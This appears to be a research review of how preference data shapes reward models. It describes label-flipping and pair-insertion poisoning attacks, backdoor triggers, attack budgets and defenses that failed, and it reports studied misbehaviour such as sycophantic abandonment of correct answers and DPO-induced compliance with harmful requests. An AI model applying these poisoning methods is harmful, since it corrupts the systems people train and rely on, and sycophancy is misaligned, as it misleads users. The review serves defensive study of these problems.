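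A single reversed preference usually matters less in a reward model than on a leaderboard, where rank itself matters. Reinforcement learning uses the scores, so two responses that differ by 0.05 earn nearly the same reward whichever is ahead. With rejection sampling, a reversal can change which response the policy learns from, but only when the reward model rates the two almost equally. The consequences are more serious when many close preferences depend on the same few training pairs. If a slight preference for plain answers over flattering ones depends on a few dozen pairs, removing them could reverse the choice on thousands of prompts.

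## How few altered or inserted pairs can redirect a reward model?

In one safety reward model, flipping about 90 of 30,000 labels was enough to move a single chosen response from the lowest scores to the highest. Making a reward model worse at judging a whole subject has taken hundreds or thousands of flips. Flipping a label usually changes the model more than deleting the pair. An attacker who inserts pairs can also influence scores on subjects that the untampered data barely covers.

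### Promoting or demoting one response

Wu, Wang and colleagues carried out the main direct study of reward model poisoning in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (2024). Their attacker, like a dishonest labeler, can flip labels but cannot change the prompts or responses. The attacker tries to promote or demote one target response, and success depends on how often the target outscores other responses. To make the task hard, Wu, Wang and colleagues promoted the response that the clean reward model scored lowest and demoted the one it scored highest.

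The safety reward model was LLaMA-7B trained on 30,000 pairs, each labeled for which response was less harmful. Flipping 0.3 percent of the labels was enough for the best attacks to succeed 100 percent of the time in both directions. Accuracy on held-out comparisons hardly fell, because one response has little effect on an average over many. A developer who checked only that accuracy would have no reason to suspect an attack.

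The researchers also used poisoned reward models to train a policy by reinforcement learning. This time the target was a random response, which the policy chose less than 1 percent of the time without an attack. The policy chose it 93 percent of the time with 1 percent of labels flipped, 93.5 percent with 3 percent flipped, and 99 percent with 5 percent flipped. The smallest attack in this experiment flipped about 300 labels, so we can't tell from these results whether 90 flips would have been enough to change the policy.

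Wu and colleagues attribute the result to the structure of the dataset. It draws on a limited set of prompts and responses, so many pairs contain the same response or similar ones. Flipping the labels on those pairs repeatedly pushes the reward model in the same direction. In many other preference datasets, a response usually appears in only one comparison, so the same attack might need more flips.

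Most of the other tasks needed more pairs. The researchers trained reward models on simulated robot movements, Atari games and Amazon product reviews. The table shows how well the best attacks promoted their targets.

| Task | Labels flipped | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Safety comparisons, LLaMA-7B | 0.3% | 100% |
| Product reviews, neural network | 1% | 60–70% |
| Product reviews, neural network | 5% | 100% |
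| Product reviews, linear model | 10% | 100% |
| Hopper robot | 5% | Over 60% |
| Hopper robot | 10% | About 90% |
| Reacher and Walker robots | 10% | Just over 50% |
| Atari games | 5% | Nearly 50% |

Demotion was somewhat easier than promotion on the robot tasks, and on Hopper it succeeded almost 100 percent of the time with 1 percent of labels flipped. On product reviews, redirecting the linear reward model took twice as many flips as redirecting the neural network, although they were almost equally accurate on clean data (91.5 and 92.3 percent). This is one comparison on one dataset, but it suggests that a frozen base with a linear head may be harder to redirect.

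The attacker did not need accurate influence estimates. One family of attacks used the influence formula to estimate the effect of each flip, but this took too much computation for LLaMA-7B. Simpler methods that skip this calculation produced the 100 percent result on that model, and they also did better than the influence-based attacks on product reviews with the neural network.

The LLaMA-7B result comes from a single run with one target, while the other tasks had five runs each. Chance differences between training runs are unlikely to move a response from the lowest score to the highest. The choice of target is a bigger source of uncertainty, because a target with few similar responses in the data could require many more flips.

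Wu and colleagues note that only 70 people labeled the larger collection behind this dataset, so four dishonest labelers could corrupt nearly 6 percent of it. If 70 people shared the 30,000 pairs equally, each would label about 430, so ninety labels is a small part of one person's work. But a labeler sees only some of the pairs, and the ones useful to an attacker may have gone to someone else. In the robot and Atari experiments, attacks weakened fairly slowly as the attacker had access to less of the data. The researchers did not report this test for the safety model.

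### Defenses that did not stop the attack

Wu and colleagues tried three defenses on the safety model, and none had a significant effect on the best attacks:

- **Spectral outlier removal** deletes pairs whose numerical representations stand out from the rest. A flipped pair contains the same ordinary text as before, so it need not stand out.
- **High-loss removal** trains a model, deletes the pairs it fits worst and trains again. The researchers set the number of deletions at 1.5 times the number of flips, which a real developer would not know.
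- **Randomization**, in a version called ALIBI, adds noise to the labels and then corrects for it statistically, so that no single label has much effect.

Removing high-loss pairs probably fails as a defense because the flipped pairs have low loss once the attack has trained the reward model to score the target highly. The unaltered pairs that still rank the target low have higher loss, so the defense could delete those instead.

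Randomization worked better in other settings. On product reviews with 10 percent of labels flipped, it cut the attack's success rate from 100 percent to about 60 percent for promotion and 40 percent for demotion. It also helped considerably on two of the three robot tasks. A fourth defense, Meta-Sift, was impractical for a model as large as LLaMA-7B. None of the four defenses uses influence scores, so their failures are not evidence about whether attribution can detect altered pairs.

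### From narrow targets to broad shifts

Earlier attacks poisoned a few percent of the preference data. In 2023, Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr planted a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave only when a prompt contains a secret trigger. Poisoning 0.5 percent of the data made the reward model less accurate on prompts with the trigger, but planting the backdoor in the policy generally required about 5 percent. *RLHFPoison* (2023) flipped 5 percent of labels to make a policy write longer answers. *Best-of-Venom* (2024) inserted pairs equal to 1 to 5 percent of the original dataset, which led a policy to mention a chosen entity favorably or unfavorably. *PoisonBench* (2024) tested many models trained on preference data and found a log-linear relationship between the share of poisoned pairs and the strength of the effect.

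These budgets are not directly comparable, because some attacks aim to change more of the reward model's judgments than others. Promoting one response leaves most judgments unchanged. To make the model favor longer answers, or misjudge safety in general, an attack must outweigh the many unaltered pairs that support the original judgment.

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *SAFER*, provide the best direct evidence on a broad shift. They trained reward models with one and three billion parameters on about 102,000 safety comparisons. They then flipped labels, either at random or on pairs chosen for their relevance to safety, and trained new models. The table gives the models' scores on the safety portion of RewardBench, a standard set of test comparisons.

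| Labels flipped | 1B, chosen flips | 1B, random flips | 3B, chosen flips | 3B, random flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 92.3 | 94.9 | 94.9 |
| 0.5% (about 510) | 83.1 | 93.2 | 86.9 | 94.7 |
| 1% (about 1,020) | 79.7 | 91.9 | 84.2 | 94.5 |
| 2.5% (about 2,550) | 78.1 | 92.0 | 82.2 | 93.9 |
| 5% (about 5,100) | 71.8 | 92.8 | 75.1 | 93.9 |

Flipping the first 510 selected pairs lowered the smaller model's safety score by 9 points, and flipping ten times as many lowered it by 21. Even then, the model ranked most safety comparisons correctly. Its score on ordinary chat comparisons did not fall, so a developer who tested only chat would have missed the damage.

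Random flips had almost no effect on safety, even at 5 percent. If correct labels favor a response 95 percent of the time, flipping a random 5 percent of them lowers that to 90.5 percent, and the response still wins. The bad labels have to consistently favor the same kind of response to change which one wins. The overall rate of labeling errors is therefore a poor guide to how well a reward model would withstand deliberate tampering.

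Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, measured another broad shift, toward longer answers. They used the RLHFPoison method to flip 5 percent of labels in two datasets and trained three language models on each with DPO. Compared with models trained on clean data, the models' answers were 25 to 44 percent longer on the dataset of 73,907 pairs and 55 to 163 percent longer on the dataset of 160,800 pairs. A more efficient choice of flips used 8 to 30 percent fewer and still lengthened the answers, although by less on the larger dataset.

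A policy can learn a poisoned preference without consistently acting on it. In a DPO experiment in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), 10 percent of the pairs favored responses with a negative stance toward AI. Both models learned to prefer those responses on nearly all the poisoned training pairs, but their responses to new prompts only partly reflected that preference. The paper suggests this may be because DPO focuses on the margin between responses, but that would not protect a reward model, which only has to score them.

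### When a given number of flips can reach a target

Theory can sometimes show that no attack within a given budget will work. Yang and colleagues study DPO with log-linear policies, where each response's log-probability is a linear function of fixed features, up to a constant for each prompt. In that setting, flipping pair i shifts the gradient of the training loss by a fixed vector, vᵢ. Let θ* be the parameters an attacker wants and G the gradient of the clean loss there, added up over all pairs. Training on the altered data ends exactly at θ* if the shifts from the flipped pairs satisfy

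Σ vᵢ = −G.

So a target is reachable with K flips if some K of these vectors add up to −G. If their sum is a distance ε from −G, the trained parameters are at most ε/m from θ*, where m is the minimum curvature of the loss. Deciding whether a suitable set exists is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently.

It is much easier to prove that K flips are too few. The simplest bound says that K must be at least (‖G‖ − ε)/B, where B is the length of the longest shift. A sharper certificate rules out every attack with K flips if

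(‖G‖ − ε)² > B² [K + μK(K − 1)].

Here μ is the coherence of the dataset, the largest cosine similarity between any two of the shifts, ignoring sign. Suppose B = 1, K = 10 and the attacker must hit the target exactly. If all the shifts are at right angles to each other, the certificate rules out any target where ‖G‖ is more than 3.2. The threshold rises to 4.4 when μ = 0.1 and to 10 when μ = 1. Flips that push in the same direction add up, which fits Wu and colleagues' explanation of why a dataset full of recurring responses is easy to attack.

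A second certificate replaces the right-hand side with K times the square of the spectral norm, which measures how strongly the shifts line up along a single direction. If a dataset passes neither certificate, an attack may still be impossible.

The reasoning also applies to a reward model with frozen features and a linear head, but the certificates have two practical weaknesses. Coherence depends on the two most similar pairs, so a single exact duplicate raises μ to 1 and reduces the sharper certificate to the simple bound. The certificates also protect against only one exact set of parameters. An attacker who wants the reward model to favor the painkiller brand would accept any parameters that achieve this, so a developer would have to rule out all of them.

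In their experiments on real preferences, Yang and colleagues used only 50 and 401 pairs, and they built the targets from known sets of 7 and 10 flips. Their algorithms could recover those flips, and retraining on the altered data moved the policy close to the target. These results support the theory, but they don't show how many flips a realistic target would require.

Kusaka and colleagues take a different approach to finding the minimum number of flipped labels. With frozen features, the labels affect a linear reward model only through the sum, over all pairs, of the preferred response's features minus the rejected response's. Different sets of flips can produce the same sum and therefore the same reward model, so the most obvious set may be much larger than necessary. In their simulations, smaller sets were found once the dataset had about five times as many pairs as features.

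They also derive a lower bound. Take any set of label changes that produces the target reward model, and let u be the part of it that the features can register, with one entry per pair. An attack then needs at least

Σ uᵢ² / max |uᵢ|

flips. If a broad target has entries of 0.01 on each of 100,000 pairs, the minimum is 1,000 flips. If a narrow one has entries of 0.5 on 100 pairs and almost nothing elsewhere, it is about 50. The bound assumes that the attacker wants to match one reward function exactly. When training also changes the network's inner layers, the guaranteed minimum can be much lower, although Kusaka and colleagues consider that worst case too pessimistic because training may not arrive at the solution the attacker needs.

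### Number or share

The effect of bad pairs probably depends on their share of the data when honest pairs contradict them, and on their number when none do. Suppose response A wins 60 of 100 comparisons with response B. Putting B ahead takes 11 flipped pairs or 21 inserted ones. If A wins 600 of 1,000, it takes 101 flipped pairs or 201 inserted ones, which is about the same share. But if no honest pair bears on the choice between A and B, one inserted pair can decide it, however large the rest of the dataset is.

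Yang and colleagues' simple bound leads to the same distinction. If the honest pairs oppose the target, doubling them roughly doubles both G and the minimum number of flips. If the additional pairs are unrelated to the target, G stays about the same.

*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) proves that inserting a number of pairs proportional to the size of the clean dataset is enough to impose a target policy, both for DPO and for reinforcement learning with a linear reward model. This is only an upper bound, so fewer pairs might also work, although Yang and colleagues cite it as showing that an attacker needs that many. Nika and colleagues also give a lower bound for DPO, but it falls as the clean dataset grows and eventually rules nothing out. They assume that the attacker knows the whole training setup and can write a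 pair with any desired difference in features, which is more than a real attacker could expect.

The strongest evidence that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data comes from outside preference learning. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. At every size, 250 poisoned documents created a backdoor that made the model write gibberish after a trigger, even though the largest models saw over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. In supervised fine-tuning, the number of poisoned examples remained the main factor in the attack's success when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

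Most of that additional clean data was harmless instructions without the trigger, so it did not contradict the backdoor. The same might be true for a preference attack with a rare trigger. But if an attack tried to make a reward model favor long answers, honest comparisons throughout the dataset would contradict it.

Even a backdoor's success depends on more than the number of poisoned examples. In the fine-tuning experiments in *Pick Your Poison* (2026), different sets with the same number of poisoned examples had success rates from 3 to 80 percent. Later training can also matter. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 2 percent of the fine-tuning data produced a backdoor that worked more than 90 percent of the time, but DPO on clean pairs then deactivated it.

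Souly and colleagues point out that earlier attacks on preference data did not vary the mix of clean and poisoned examples, and no later study appears to have done so for a reward model. Kusaka and colleagues used two datasets with the same share of flipped pairs. The larger dataset had more flips in total and produced the bigger change in length, but the datasets also differ in content, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of flips from that of their share.

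If reward models follow the same pattern, collecting more data protects them only when the new pairs cover the subject the attacker targeted. A few hundred genuine comparisons of answers about painkillers could outweigh twenty inserted pairs that favor one brand, but 100,000 about cooking would do little to dilute them.

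## Which learned behaviors cannot be traced to a few pairs?

Some behaviors depend on too much of the training data to be traced to a few pairs. Removing 60,000 preference pairs did not stop one language model from abandoning correct answers under pressure. By contrast, an attacker could promote one response in a safety reward model by flipping about 90 labels. Most of the evidence comes from DPO and from supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example responses. The DPO results apply more closely to reward models.

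### A harmful behavior that researchers could trace

Both before and after DPO, the open language model OLMo 2 7B refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. When the request also set a 50-word limit, the earlier version still refused, but the DPO version complied 95 percent of the time.

To find the pairs responsible, Goodfire's researchers ranked the 378,000 DPO pairs with their probe, then changed the highest-ranked ones and repeated DPO from the same starting model. On 120 requests of this kind from real conversations, removing the top 30,000 pairs cut the rate of harmful responses by 63 percent. Swapping their labels cut it by 78 percent, with a small loss in math performance. In the top five pairs, the preferred response complied with a crude or explicit request that the rejected response refused. GPT-4o had chosen the preferred responses by grading them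 against a rubric, so a single flaw in its grading could have produced thousands of similar pairs.

The researchers also ranked the pairs using LESS, the gradient method, and an AI judge, GPT-5-mini. The judge rated the toxicity of both responses in each pair, and the pairs were ranked by the difference. Both methods beat the probe at the smallest removal, and the probe did better only when more pairs were removed. A developer who plans to read a few thousand suspicious pairs might therefore do better with the judge or with LESS.

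Scoring the dataset cost about $30 with the probe, $320 with LESS and $500 with the judge. The $30 doesn't include the work of building the probe. To find its 150 prompts, the researchers generated 8,000 candidates and sampled 100 responses to each from both versions of the model, with and without the formatting instruction. GPT-5-mini then scored all 3.2 million responses. LESS used the same 150 prompts, while the judge needed only a definition of toxicity.

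The largest reduction, 84 percent, came from removing whole sources. Twenty language models had written the responses, and the researchers dropped every pair containing a response from any of the four ranked as contributing most to the behavior. If all 20 models had written equal shares of the responses, this would have removed about 37 percent of the pairs. Math performance did not fall significantly. Each ranking method picked a different four, and the best set came from a variant of the probe that scored each pair by its closest match among the 150 examples instead of by their average.

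Even this behavior could not be traced to a few pairs. The 30,000 pairs made up 8 percent of the dataset, and removing them still left more than a third of the harmful responses. The dataset also contained pairs that rewarded refusing similar requests, so the behavior depended on the balance between the two opposing groups of pairs.

### Sycophancy spread across a dataset

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that the same probe method failed on a different behavior. They asked OLMo 3 7B factual questions that it answered correctly, then challenged each answer with a reply such as "Are you sure?" The model switched to a wrong answer 12 percent of the time before DPO and 32 percent of the time after.

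Almost none of the 260,000 DPO pairs resemble this situation. Only 4 percent have more than one turn of conversation, and the user corrects a fact in only 11 pairs. An AI judge found that 5.9 percent of preferred responses and 6.4 percent of rejected ones agreed with the user's stance. When only one of the two responses endorsed a false claim by the user, that response was preferred only 10.6 percent of the time. Someone reading the pairs would conclude that they discourage sycophancy.

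Removing the 60,000 pairs that the probe ranked highest did not reduce sycophancy. The researchers also used another scoring method to pick the 25,000 pairs most likely to encourage sycophancy, but training on those made the model barely more sycophantic than training on 25,000 random pairs. Sycophancy rose steadily with the number of random pairs, and it took at least 75,000 to match the original model. The researchers conclude that a developer could discard over 70 percent of the dataset without affecting sycophancy.

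That conclusion depends on which pairs remain. The 75,000 pairs came from the half of the dataset in which a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote every preferred response and a small one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote every rejected response. Training only on the other half, where GPT-4.1 chose between responses from many models, produced less than half of the increase. Much of the behavior can therefore be traced to the Qwen3 half of the dataset, though not to particular pairs.

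The likely cause is a difference between the two models that wrote the responses. Qwen3-32B gave in to pressure 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. When one model, C, writes every preferred response and another, R, writes every rejected one, the reward that best explains the labels is

r(y) = log [p_C(y) / p_R(y)],

where p_C(y) and p_R(y) are the probabilities that each model would write response y. This reward is high for anything C does more often than R, whether or not it is desirable. Blank and colleagues trained 15 models on responses from different pairs of writers. The logarithm of the ratio between the two writers' sycophancy rates explained 76 percent of the variation in the trained models' sycophancy. Reversing the labels on the original Qwen pairs lowered the rate to 0.6 percent.

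The formula comes from the Bradley-Terry loss, so it also applies to an ordinary reward model. If a reward model distinguished responses only by whether they gave in to pressure, and its training data contained enough such conversations, it would score giving in at least ln 22.5, or 3.1, higher than standing firm. Real preference data contains few such conversations, so a reward model would have to generalize from other differences between the writers. Blank and colleagues did not test a separate reward model, but they found that six other training methods that contrast two kinds of response produced at least as much sycophancy as DPO, while imitating the preferred responses alone produced less than half the increase. This makes it more likely that a reward model, which also learns from contrasts, would be affected.

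### Sycophancy in human comparisons

Human labelers could also introduce sycophancy by preferring responses that agree with them. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) looked for this tendency in three sets of human comparisons. It did not train a reward model on them or score the influence of individual pairs. An AI grader rated how strongly each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The table shows how often labelers preferred the response that agreed more with the user, minus how often they preferred the one that agreed less.

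| Comparisons | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

The researchers conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate. Chatbot Arena fits this description less well than the other two because its gap is larger for invalid moral claims than for valid factual ones. The general pattern still makes attribution difficult, because a pair that rewards agreeing with a correct user is a good pair, yet thousands of them could lead a reward model to associate agreement with a high score. Removing the mistaken pairs would not remove that association.

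Some sycophancy also depends on the context in the prompt. Across 14 models, placing a matching user profile directly before the question increased inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points, with no change to the training data. A developer investigating a sycophantic reply should check the context before searching the preference pairs.

### Traits that were already there

In a 2026 Alignment Forum post, Rosser and Lee report a broader failure of filtering, this time in supervised fine-tuning. They fine-tuned a partly trained version of OLMo 3 7B on 25,000 examples and studied seven behaviors, including using bold text, presenting both sides of an argument, leaning liberal, and telling users that their feelings are valid. For each behavior, they ranked the examples with an AI judge, probes, activation comparisons, and EK-FAC, then removed the top 10 or 25 percent and retrained.

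For most behaviors, removing the highest-ranked examples worked no better than removing random ones. Fewer than 0.2 percent of the examples contained both "valid" and a word such as "feeling" or "concern", yet removing the top 10 percent did not make the model validate feelings any less. Refusing harmful requests was the exception. Removing the highest-ranked examples reduced refusals, and adding them to a training set of coding problems restored the behavior.

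The researchers checked their methods on a problem with a known cause. They mixed 6,000 ordinary conversations with 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which makes a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Each method then removed 6,000 examples.

| Method | Share of the bad examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | – | 18.7% |
| Random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
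| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Comparison of activations | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| AI judge | 97.3% | 0% |

The judge and the probe can clearly find bad examples that differ plainly from the rest. EK-FAC removed more bad examples than comparing activations did but reduced misalignment much less, so the number of bad examples removed is an imperfect guide to the effect on misalignment. The control is also an easy test, because half the data was bad and all of it came from one source.

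Rosser and Lee suggest that fine-tuning mostly brought out traits the model already had. In their account, earlier training included enough conversations to give the model an assistant-like character, and fine-tuning on almost any chat data brought out the whole character. Training on coding problems alone produced every behavior except increased refusal, although bold text and validating feelings were less prominent. Making the original model begin its reasoning with "Okay," also made it more like the fine-tuned model on most behaviors, but did not increase refusals.

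Validating feelings does not fit this explanation neatly. The tests suggested that the model had learned it during fine-tuning, yet filtering did not remove it. Filtering worked somewhat better, particularly for this behavior, when the researchers started from an earlier version of the model that had seen less conversation. They acknowledge that the signal might instead be spread subtly across all the examples. Their fine-tuned model was also a rough stand-in for a finished assistant, since it gave a usable answer 49 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for the published OLMo 3 model.

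Reward models also inherit traits from the language models they are built on. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compares reward models built on two families of language models, Llama and Gemma, and finds systematic differences in the values their scores favor. The differences persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models and controlled for the source and amount of preference data. Ranking preference pairs by influence cannot explain a difference between two reward models trained on the same pairs.

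### When every example pushes the same way

In Rosser and Lee's control, half of the examples were harmless. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) studied supervised fine-tuning on data in which every example was harmful. After they trained OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, about 45 percent of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. They then removed a fifth of the examples and retrained with 12 different seeds.

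Removing a random fifth of the examples made almost no difference. Removing the fifth with the highest influence scores lowered the rate to about 40 percent, and removing the fifth with the lowest raised it to almost 55 percent. The scores were therefore informative, and not only at the extremes. When the researchers divided the ranked examples into ten groups and trained on each separately, groups with higher scores generally produced more misalignment.

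But no small group of examples was necessary, since a random 5 percent, about 300, produced at least as much misalignment as the full set. Even if an influence ranking correctly identifies the strongest examples, deleting them can achieve little because the remaining ones are more than enough to produce the behavior, a form of masking that spans the whole dataset.

The most influential examples also varied between models. Influence scores from one model helped filter data for another, but less well than the second model's own scores. If developers computed scores on a small reward model to save money, those scores would probably also filter data for a larger model less well than the larger model's own.

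### Attributing a change to the whole dataset

If a behavior depends on many pairs, researchers can add up their influence instead of looking for the worst ones. In *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2025), Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju did this for reward models, DPO and supervised fine-tuning. They trained four language models on about 100,000 comparisons from Anthropic's HH dataset. On average, the models became 31 percent better at recognizing immoral actions, but stereotypical bias rose by 150 percent, truthfulness fell by 25 percent and leaks of private information rose by 12 percent. Most of the change in bias and truthfulness came from supervised fine-tuning, which used only the preferred responses, so the comparisons were not the main cause.

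The researchers used DataInf to estimate each pair's influence on these changes. For reinforcement learning, they computed the scores on the reward model. They then summarized all n pairs in one number,

c = −(1/n) Σᵢ I(zᵢ) / maxⱼ |I(zⱼ)|,

which lies between −1 and 1. The reward model's values ranged from −0.017 to 0.088. The researchers interpret low values as a sign that a few pairs drive most of the change.

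A low value of c does not show that influence is concentrated in a few pairs. If half the pairs had an influence of 1 and the other half −1, c would be zero, although every pair mattered equally. If one of 100,000 pairs had 100 times the influence of each other pair, and all pushed in the same direction, c would be about 0.01, although that pair supplied 0.1 percent of the total. The share of total influence that comes from the top 1 percent of pairs would be a better measure of concentration. The researchers also did not retrain the model without the pairs they identified.

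Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, predicted the effects of DPO from the dataset before training. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into many features, some of which correspond to recognizable concepts. For each group of similar pairs, they measured how much more often a concept appeared in the preferred responses than in the rejected ones, then subtracted the same difference for the rest of the dataset. They applied this method to the OLMo 3 pairs and trained Llama-3.1-8B on them.

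The predictions explained 90 percent of the variation in how much concepts changed after training, but only 58 percent for concepts tied to particular kinds of prompt. Some of those kinds of prompt made up only about 0.1 percent of the data, or 260 pairs, which may be too few to change the model noticeably. The method correctly predicted that DPO would weaken the model's refusals of harmful requests. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, a summary of the same work, traces this partly to pairs in which the preferred response accepted a fictional setting as an excuse for harmful content.

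Finding a small group of pairs did not guarantee a fix. One group rewarded writing questionable fan fiction, but DPO still increased the behavior after the researchers filtered out the matching pairs. They found a much larger group of similar examples in the earlier supervised fine-tuning data, and suggest that other DPO pairs amplified what the model had learned from them. They also tried to prevent three other prompt-specific behaviors, but the improvement was statistically significant for only one, inventing web links.

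Bhalla and colleagues found that DPO barely changed general sycophancy, while Blank and colleagues, using the same dataset, saw sycophancy more than double, including on a Llama-based model. The results probably differ because the two groups measured sycophancy differently. Blank and colleagues counted correct answers that the model abandoned under pressure, while Bhalla and colleagues used a broader set of tests on which the model already scored high before DPO. The number of preference pairs responsible for sycophancy may therefore depend on which kind a developer measures.

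### What makes influence concentrated or spread out

A behavior is easier to trace when the pairs responsible for it look different from the rest and few other pairs have the same effect. The OLMo 2 weakness came close to this, and removing 8 percent of the pairs cut it by 63 percent. If every pair had contributed equally, the cut would have been about 8 percent. With the bad career advice, removing the top 20 percent of examples cut misalignment by only about 11 percent, because so many of the remaining examples taught the same thing.

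Influence also spreads across many pairs when the labels correlate with a feature found throughout the dataset, such as which model wrote the response. Each pair then has an effect too small for a reader to notice. If the starting model already has a trait, many unrelated pairs may be enough to bring it out, and the examples that created the trait may belong to an earlier stage of training.

A developer cannot distinguish these cases from an influence ranking alone, because some pairs will rank highest whether or not they matter much. The developer can check by training on random subsets of different sizes, as Blank and colleagues did. If a random third of the pairs produces the full behavior, removing a few highly ranked pairs is unlikely to eliminate it. Leaving out one source at a time is then a better experiment. With 20 sources, it takes only 20 training runs, or 40 GPU-hours if each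 run takes two GPU-hours.

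## How well do the methods find mislabeled pairs?

Influence scores can reduce the number of pairs a reviewer must read to find mislabeled ones, provided the developer has a small set of trusted comparisons that resembles the training data. In the most direct test on a reward model, people judged 47 of the 100 pairs scored as most harmful to be mislabeled, compared with 13 of 100 random pairs. Methods that need less compute may do as well on some kinds of error, but no published study appears to have compared all the methods on the same data.

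### How common wrong labels are

People who label preference data often disagree. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites agreement of about 63 percent between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers, and about 73 percent among OpenAI's labelers. If every comparison had a right answer and two labelers made independent mistakes at the same rate, 63 percent agreement would mean that each was wrong about 25 percent of the time, and 73 percent agreement would mean about 16 percent.

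Reward models also score the rejected response above the chosen one on many of the pairs they were trained on. Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on Anthropic's HH dataset, shuffling the data each time. For about 25 percent of the training pairs, the rejected response had the higher average reward. *RLTHF* (2025) reports the same figure for a single reward model on HH, and 20 percent on TL;DR, a dataset of summaries. These percentages are not label error rates, because a reward model can misrank a correctly labeled pair.

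Labelers often disagree for reasons other than error. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two datasets in which several people judged each pair. Labelers clearly disagreed on 39 percent of the pairs in one and 24 percent in the other. Over 75 percent of these disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or an ambiguous prompt. Mistakes in the responses, which some labelers may have missed, contributed to 14 percent of the disagreements in one dataset and 24 percent in the other. Standard reward models trained on this data favored one response about as strongly on disputed pairs as on agreed ones. A large negative margin may therefore mean only that the labeler had a preference that most labelers don't share.

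Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2024) read a sample of HH for *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* and found six sources of unreliable labels, only one of which was plain mislabeling. In their example of mislabeling, a user who likes the idea of board games for a date asks for other activities. The response labeled as preferred keeps talking about board games, while the rejected one suggests dancing, hiking and cooking together. Among pairs with low agreement, 94 percent of the unreliability came from subjective questions, different criteria or different thresholds for the same criterion. In other pairs, both responses were harmful or false, so neither label would have been right.

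Random labeling mistakes can also bias a reward model in a particular direction, such as toward long answers. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) swapped random labels in HH and trained new reward models. Swapping 16 percent of the labels halved one model's average reward margin, while a larger model's margin halved at 33 percent. The correlation between answer length and score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 when half were swapped, so a reward model's preference for long answers doesn't prove that the labelers preferred them.

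### Finding flipped labels in a reward model

Min and colleagues flipped labels deliberately, so they knew which pairs a detector should find. In two experiments, they trained Llama-3-8B as a reward model on 15,000 HH pairs. For the first, they marked the longer response as preferred in a random fifth of the pairs, which changed 6.56 percent of all labels. For the second, they had two AI models rate how sycophantic each response was, then flipped 4.17 percent of the labels so that the more sycophantic response was preferred. The AI ratings had a correlation of 0.56 with human ratings, close to the 0.62 between two people's ratings.

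The area under the ROC curve (AUC) measures how well a detector separates flipped pairs from unflipped ones. The curve shows, for every cutoff, the share of flipped pairs the detector catches and the share of unflipped pairs it wrongly flags. The area under it is the probability that a random flipped pair scores higher than a random unflipped one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Influence scores reached an AUC of 0.80 for length and 0.71 for sycophancy.

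The other methods did little better than guessing. Two used the reward model's predicted probabilities. One of these measured the model's confidence in the label, and the other measured the entropy of the prediction, which is highest when the model gives both responses equal probability. Another two, Mahalanobis distance and nearest neighbors, measured how far a pair's activations were from those of the validation pairs. The researchers gave these two an advantage by picking whichever of the 32 layers worked best.

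For a single reward model, three popular detectors rank the pairs in the same order: the model's confidence in the label, training loss and reward margin. They therefore have the same AUC, which was 0.62 for length and 0.59 for sycophancy. Both values are low, probably for the same reason that removing high-loss pairs failed against poisoning: the model had already learned to fit the flipped pairs.

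Min and colleagues also asked GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-Pro which response was more helpful. When influence scores flagged the same share of unflipped pairs as GPT-4o, they detected 5.3 percentage points more of the flipped pairs for length and 14.8 points more for sycophancy. The advantage over Gemini was 25.6 points for length and 11.9 for sycophancy. Giving Gemini up to 50 examples instead of three did not help. Both judges date from 2024, so a current model might well close the gap.

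Every flipped pair in the length experiment prefers the longer response, so a detector could have succeeded using length alone. Min and colleagues did not test such a detector, but their figures suggest that flagging every pair with a longer preferred response would catch all the flipped pairs and about 72 percent of the others, for an estimated AUC of 0.64. Influence scores did clearly better, so they must reflect more than which response was longer.

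### How many pairs a reviewer would have to read

Most pairs are correctly labeled, so even at an AUC of 0.80, a modest rate of false alarms gives a reviewer many correct pairs to read. The paper's appendix reports the share of unflipped pairs that each method leaves unflagged when it flags 80 percent of the flipped ones. For influence scores on length, that share is 66.4 percent. The experiment had 984 flipped pairs and 14,016 unflipped ones, so a reviewer would find 787 flipped pairs and read 4,709 unflipped ones, or about six for each flipped pair found. The table gives the same calculation for every method.

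| Order of reading | AUC, length | AUC, sycophancy | Unflipped pairs read per flipped pair, length | Unflipped pairs read per flipped pair, sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | 0.800 | 0.711 | 6 | 15 |
| Confidence, loss or margin | 0.616 | 0.585 | 11 | 20 |
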